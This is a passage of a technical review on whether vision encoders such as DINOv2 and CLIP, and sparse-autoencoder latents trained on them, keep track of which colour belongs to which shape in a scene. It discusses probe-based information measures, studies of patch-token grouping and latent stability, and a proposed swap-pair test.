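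The experiments with position codes show quite precisely where some errors arise. Assouel and colleagues changed only a vector inside the language model, so the unchanged image tokens must already have contained the colours and shapes that the model then reported correctly. An SAE trained on those tokens could have had all the right latents active in the right places while the model gave a wrong answer. The success of pointing locates the errors less precisely, because Haputhanthri and Campbell fine-tuned the full model and may have changed the image vectors too.

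Campbell and colleagues argue that a model can mistake a red L and a green T for a green L only if it uses the same colour and shape codes across objects, because separate codes for each combination would leave nothing to confuse. This slightly overstates the case, because conjunction codes in superposition also interfere with each other in crowded scenes. But if the directions of those conjunction codes were unrelated, the model would falsely report all absent combinations equally often, instead of mostly those that recombine features in the scene. This pattern suggests that objects share attribute codes in the model, whether or not an SAE gives those codes their own latents.

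For patch tokens, Assouel and colleagues' results also suggest that a list of active attribute latents leaves out the position that ties the attributes together, which the model needs. An experimenter should be able to test whether an SAE preserves this by replacing a model's image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions and asking about swap pairs that the model normally gets right. If the model still named the right colours and shapes but paired them wrongly, the SAE would have kept the attributes but lost the binding between them.

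## How much binding information vision encoders hold, and where

Huang and colleagues devised a way to measure how much information a vector holds about which colour goes with which shape, separately from how much it holds about the colours and shapes in the picture. This separation is needed to tell whether a vision encoder has lost a pairing. The measure gives very different results for summary tokens and patch tokens.

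### Binding information in bits

The measure starts from a scene's object code O, which lists the combinations present, such as red square. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about this list, in bits, before anyone looks at the encoder's vectors Z. The binding information in Z is the amount by which it reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z).$$

Some of this reduction comes from the features alone, because a vector that indicates no red in the picture also rules out a red square. Since the object code determines the feature code F, the information that goes beyond the features is a simple difference:

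$$I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z).$$

Nobody can compute H(O|Z) directly, so Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict which combinations are present. A probe's cross-entropy loss is never lower than H(O|Z), so a weak probe underestimates the information in the vector. They therefore tried three kinds: a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries; a quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of entries; and a four-layer neural network.

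The main image set, ColorShape, is deliberately crowded. Each image uses six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and shows 18 of the 36 possible colour-shape combinations at random positions without overlap. Every chosen colour and shape appears at least once. A given set of colours and shapes allows about eight billion possible lists of objects, so knowing all the features still leaves 32.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects are present. The test images used sets of colours and shapes that did not occur together in training.

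The encoder was the Large version of DINOv2.

| Vectors | Probe | Binding information | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token | quadratic | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token | deep network | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| Patch tokens | attention | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

For each combination, the attention probe learns how to weight the patch tokens, averages them with those weights, and applies a quadratic probe to the result. When the combination was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on the correct object.

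The summary token and the patch tokens represent features about equally well. In predicting features, the best probes made 91.2% fewer errors than a trivial guess when using the summary token, and 91.6% fewer when using the patch tokens. The information missing from the summary token is mostly about the objects.

The 0.8% for linear probes somewhat understates the binding information they find. Huang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting 5.4 bits of feature information, the amount a quadratic probe had found. A linear probe found only 2.6 bits, and subtracting that instead leaves 3.1 bits, or about 9%. Either way, linear probes miss most of what the other probes find.

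### Why products help

A vector can contain a pairing that cannot be recovered from any weighted sum of its entries. For example, suppose an encoder records whether red is on the left and whether the square is on the left, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Scene | Left | Right | Red on left | Square on left | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red square | blue circle | 1 | 1 | red |
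| B | blue square | red circle | 0 | 1 | blue |
| C | blue circle | red square | 0 | 0 | red |
| D | red circle | blue square | 1 | 0 | blue |

The square is red whenever the two entries agree. But for any choice of weights, the scores of A and C add up to the same total as the scores of B and D, so no threshold can separate A and C from B and D. Multiplying the two entries works because the product can show whether they agree.

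DINOv2's summary token may work somewhat like this. Huang and colleagues tested a restricted quadratic probe that reuses one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape across all combinations. For a red square, it projects the token's vector once with the "red" weights and once with the "square" weights, then takes the dot product of the two results. Its loss was only 2.4 bits higher than the unrestricted quadratic probe's. They interpret this as a conjunctive encoding built from features. The result would equally fit an encoding that keeps colours and shapes apart and gives both a shared tag, such as a location, since the dot product would then measure how well the tags match.

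The feature code leaves out how many objects have each colour or shape, and these counts could also explain part of the summary token's score. If five of the six possible red objects are in the picture, a red square is probably among them. In the ColorShape images, the colour and shape counts together account for about 20 of the 32.9 bits. A pure sum of attribute vectors contains these counts but no pairings. The 13.9 bits from the summary token could therefore come largely from counts, although the encoder is unlikely to keep such exact counts of 18 objects.

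This can't explain the 31.0 bits from the patch tokens, at least 10 of which must come from actual pairings. A cleaner version of the test would give every colour and every shape exactly three objects. That leaves 297,200 possible lists, or 18.2 bits, and knowing the counts wouldn't help identify the right one.

### CLIP on the same measure

Huang and colleagues also tested CLIP, but they gave the probe the summary token joined to the average of all the patch tokens, so their results don't show what the summary token holds by itself. The table gives the share of binding information beyond the features. Their coloured shapes came in seven colours and seven shapes, and their photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed labels.

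| Encoder | Coloured shapes | 3D blocks | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

CLIP did better than DINOv2 on most of these sets, so training on captions doesn't seem to leave an encoder with unusually little binding information. Larger input images helped CLIP on all four sets. Overlap between objects made binding harder in a separate test with DINOv2, where the share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and the blocks hid more of one another.

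The results for photographs are less certain because Huang and colleagues had to estimate the initial uncertainty, which they did by assuming that objects occur independently. Real objects often occur together, so the estimate is probably too high, which would overstate how much binding information the encoders hold.

### Linear probes on two objects

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports much better results with linear probes, one trained for each kind of object to name that object's colour from CLIP's vector for the whole image. The probes were right 96% of the time for pictures of two blocks and 95% of the time for pictures of two animals with unnatural colours. Probes on CLIP's text vectors were right nearly every time.

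The study compares these figures with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours, which is too low a baseline. A code that recorded the two colours but not which object had which would allow a correct guess 50% of the time for the animals and 56% for the blocks, which sometimes shared a colour. The researchers also trained an encoder only to list the colours present, and probes on its vectors reached 66%. CLIP's 96% is well above all of these, so its image vector does contain which object has which colour in these scenes, in a form that a weighted sum can read.

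The test scenes combined parts of the training scenes in new ways. A probe tested on a red cube beside a blue sphere had probably been trained on red cubes beside other things. The result would therefore follow if CLIP had a weak direction for "red cube" and similar directions for the other combinations of colour and shape.

The linear score on ColorShape is tiny by comparison mostly because the task is larger. With two differently coloured blocks, only one bit remains to be found once the colours are known, and 96% accuracy amounts to finding about three-quarters of it. The ColorShape images have 32.9 bits to find. The linear probe found 0.3 bits, or 3.1 by the gentler calculation, which is a tiny share of that total but not clearly less information than CLIP's probes found. The encoders also differ, and training on captions may make CLIP more likely to represent "red cube" as a unit.

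The accuracy of linear probes on CLIP also fell as scenes got larger, from about 90% with two blocks to about 60% as the number rose towards ten. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since a picture with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe named all their colours.

Another experiment in the study seems to contradict this decline. Linear classifiers detected a red sphere among red cubes and green spheres more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. The researchers argue that a list of features would barely change when the red sphere appeared. However, a sum of features would change in a way that a classifier could use. The picture has equal numbers of red things and cubes until the red sphere adds one more red thing, so a classifier that subtracts "cube" from "red" can detect the sphere without pairing colour with shape. The two-block experiment is therefore better evidence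 of binding.

Results on natural images are mixed. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) trained a small non-linear network on CLIP's image and caption vectors to recognise matching pairs from SugarCrepe, the benchmark of natural-sounding wrong captions. Its accuracy on swapped captions was 50.0% to 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. In the bag-of-words study, a single linear map on CLIP's text vectors, trained on COCO captions, raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. Some of that gain may come from learning to spot odd sentences, as with earlier training on shuffled captions. It still seems more likely that the small network failed to learn how to compare an image with a caption than that the image vectors lacked binding information.

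### What to expect from a single latent

A latent's activation depends on a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so a single latent is a linear reading and can't detect whether two other readings agree. Even linear probes trained on labelled examples find little binding information in the summary token of a crowded scene, so single latents on that token should seldom carry much of it either. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues did not train any SAEs.

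For scenes with two objects, the inference is weaker. CLIP's vectors have directions that indicate a cube's colour, and an SAE could in principle learn one as a conjunction latent. But a probe trained on labels can use a direction that accounts for very little of the variation between images, and an SAE may not give such a direction a latent because doing so would barely reduce its reconstruction error.

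The inference also doesn't apply to the whole list of active latents. In scenes A to D, the latents "red on left" and "square on left" together determine the colour of the square, although neither does alone. An SAE could therefore preserve all the binding information in a summary token without a latent that anyone would label "red square".

### Binding by place in patch tokens

In patch tokens, ordinary attribute latents can preserve a pairing by being active at the same place. If *a*ᵢ is a latent's activation at patch *i*, a simple score for "red square" is

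$$B(\text{red},\text{square})=\sum_i a_i(\text{red})\;a_i(\text{square}).$$

The score is high for a red square beside a blue circle, and zero after a swap of the colours.

This depends on how much of the other object's attributes each patch picks up. Suppose each object covers one patch, and self-attention mixes the patches so that each has a share *m* of the other object's attributes and 1 − *m* of its own. The score is then (1 − *m*)² + *m*² if the square is red and 2*m*(1 − *m*) if the square is blue. With *m* = 0.1, the scores are 0.82 and 0.18, which are easy to tell apart. With *m* = 0.3 they are 0.58 and 0.42, and with *m* = 0.5 they are equal. An SAE's threshold might help by removing the weak activations that come from the other object.

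Pooling destroys the pairing even when the patches don't mix. Researchers often reduce each latent to its average or highest activation over the image, and "red" and "square" then have the same values for both scenes of a swap pair. *BindCLIP* (2026) found a related problem in variants that pooled the similarities between words and patches. They scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe because the pooled score measured only whether something was present, not what it belonged to, so both captions could match the same region without penalty.

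Large objects raise another difficulty, because a patch in the middle of a big red square shows the colour but no outline, and the corners that make it a square may be several patches away. The "red" and "square" latents might then never be active on the same patch. To link the colour to the shape, a model needs to represent that those patches belong to one object.

Vision encoders represent, to some extent, which parts of an image belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches from a photograph belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, at a layer about three-quarters of the way through the network, and 82.9% with CLIP. It reached only 76.3% with MAE, an encoder trained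 to fill in missing parts of images, so how well an encoder represents this grouping seems to depend on the type of training.

The best probe was again quadratic. A linear probe failed, as expected, because it adds up a score for each patch and so can't detect whether two patches match. A probe that first assigns each patch to a category, such as "car", and then checks whether the categories agree also did worse than the quadratic probe, which suggests that the encoder separates individual objects as well as kinds of object. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so the probes may have relied partly on position. But in one photograph, the quadratic probe separated overlapping deer and connected parts of a single deer that were not touching.

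Li and colleagues describe each patch token as the sum of a feature part and a binding part, with the binding part confined to a few dimensions. Removing the binding part made the encoder worse at other tasks. An SAE could easily lose this part, because it contributes little to the total variation and may not correspond to anything people can name. Running the same-object probe on the SAE's reconstructions would show how much of it the SAE preserves.

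### Latents that move

Binding by place also requires a latent to be active where the attribute is. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested something close to this for CLIP. They trained SAEs on patch tokens from the last layer and took two overlapping crops of the same image, offset by one patch. The shared patches had identical pixels in both crops and differed only in their surroundings and position in the frame. A latent that depends on what is in a patch should be active on the same part of the picture in both crops.

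For each latent, they took the five images that activated it most and measured how far its activation moved between the crops, as a share of the diagonal of the overlapping area. For most latents, the activation hardly moved. In the Large version of CLIP with 224-pixel images, 4,881 of the 32,768 latents (15%) were unstable, meaning they exceeded the threshold of 0.20, or about four patches. The share was larger in the other two versions, at 29% and 32%.

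The unstable latents were active mainly on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors. These tend to appear in plain background, and earlier research suggests the encoder uses them to store information about the image as a whole. In the Large version, the unstable latents had an average total activation of 172 on outlier tokens and 3 on other tokens. So if one of these latents stood for "red", its activation on a patch of sky would not mean that the sky was red.

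Removing the stable latents' contribution lowered the score from 26.7 to 13.9 on a task that labels each region of a photograph, while removing the unstable latents' contribution lowered it only to 26.4. The stable latents therefore hold most of the information about what is where. This is only indirect evidence for binding by place, because a latent can stay in the same place in both crops and still be on the wrong object, and Ro and colleagues did not sort the latents into attributes and objects. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) also reports latents that are not tied to a place, and warns that the patches where such latents are most active may be misleading about what they represent.

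Even when latents stay in place, the language model may connect colours with shapes through position codes rather than shared patches, as in the experiments on Qwen2-VL.

### Do shared neurons cause binding errors?

If binding errors came from neurons that respond to several features, SAEs might help to fix them, because SAEs are designed to separate such features. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) argue in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* that the errors do have this cause. They showed CLIP 500 simple pictures containing one to five coloured shapes and recorded 24,576 neurons. For each neuron, they counted the shapes, colours and positions in the 30 pictures that activated it most. Many of the more selective neurons seemed to respond to several features. For example, one in layer 16 responded to squares, circles and the colour pink.

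They then tested whether features that share neurons are also harder to tell apart in CLIP's final vectors. The more two features shared neurons, by their measure, the closer together the features' average vectors were and the more often a simple classifier confused the two. They describe this correlation as weak, but conclude that superposition is a key bottleneck for binding.

The measurements don't support that conclusion. The classifier assigns each image vector to the nearer of two average vectors, one for each feature, and choosing the wrong feature counts as an error. This test can show whether CLIP confuses red with pink, but not whether it links red to the wrong shape, because both scenes in a swap pair contain red. An encoder could therefore score perfectly without encoding which colour belongs to which shape.

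The measure of sharing is also flawed, because it reflects how many neurons respond to either feature rather than how many respond to both. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues add each neuron's preferences for the two features, then sum the results over the 1,000 most selective neurons. Five hundred neurons that respond only to red and five hundred that respond only to squares would get the same total as a thousand neurons that respond equally to both.

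Their pictures of which image regions affect CLIP's match are more relevant. Given the phrase "a green square" and an image with a red square and a green circle, CLIP's match depended on regions of both shapes. This is expected if the model detects "green" and "square" separately, but it is only one example. It also doesn't show that neurons are shared, because a model with a separate neuron for every attribute could behave the same way.

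### A swap-pair test for latents

Probes have measured binding in the encoder's vectors, but no published study appears to have tested SAE latents on swap pairs, in which two objects exchange attributes. The closest work is Xiaoshan Zhou's, which uses pictures of a worker near an excavator or far from it, but these test a spatial relation rather than which object has an attribute.

A direct test would not be difficult. It needs all four scenes A to D, for many colours and shapes, with objects of equal size. Using only A and B would be a mistake, because a latent for "red on left" tells them apart without representing which shape is red. The test could then proceed as follows:

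1. Compute each latent's AUROC for separating A and C, where the square is red, from B and D, where it is blue.
2. Select the best latents on some of the images and test them on the rest. With 20 images of each pairing, the best of 65,536 latents could reach an AUROC of almost 0.9 by luck.
3. Train linear and quadratic probes on all the latents together, and on the encoder's original vectors.
4. Check any apparent conjunction latent on single objects and on scenes with other shapes and colours.

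The probes matter because a failure of single latents could have several causes.

| What separates the pairings on new images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A single latent | the SAE has a conjunction latent |
| A linear probe on all latents, but no single latent | several latents share the information |
| Only a quadratic probe on all latents | separate attributes linked by place or another tag |
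| A probe on the original vectors, but none on the latents | the SAE has lost the pairing |
| No probe on either | the encoder has probably lost the pairing |

For patch tokens, the experimenter would keep each patch's activations separate and use the score *B* to check whether "red" and "square" are active at the same patches. If they are, swapping the "red" and "blue" activations between the square's patches and the circle's should make a vision-language model report a blue square and a red circle. If its answer didn't change, the pairing would be present in the latents, but the model would be relying on other information to match colours to shapes.
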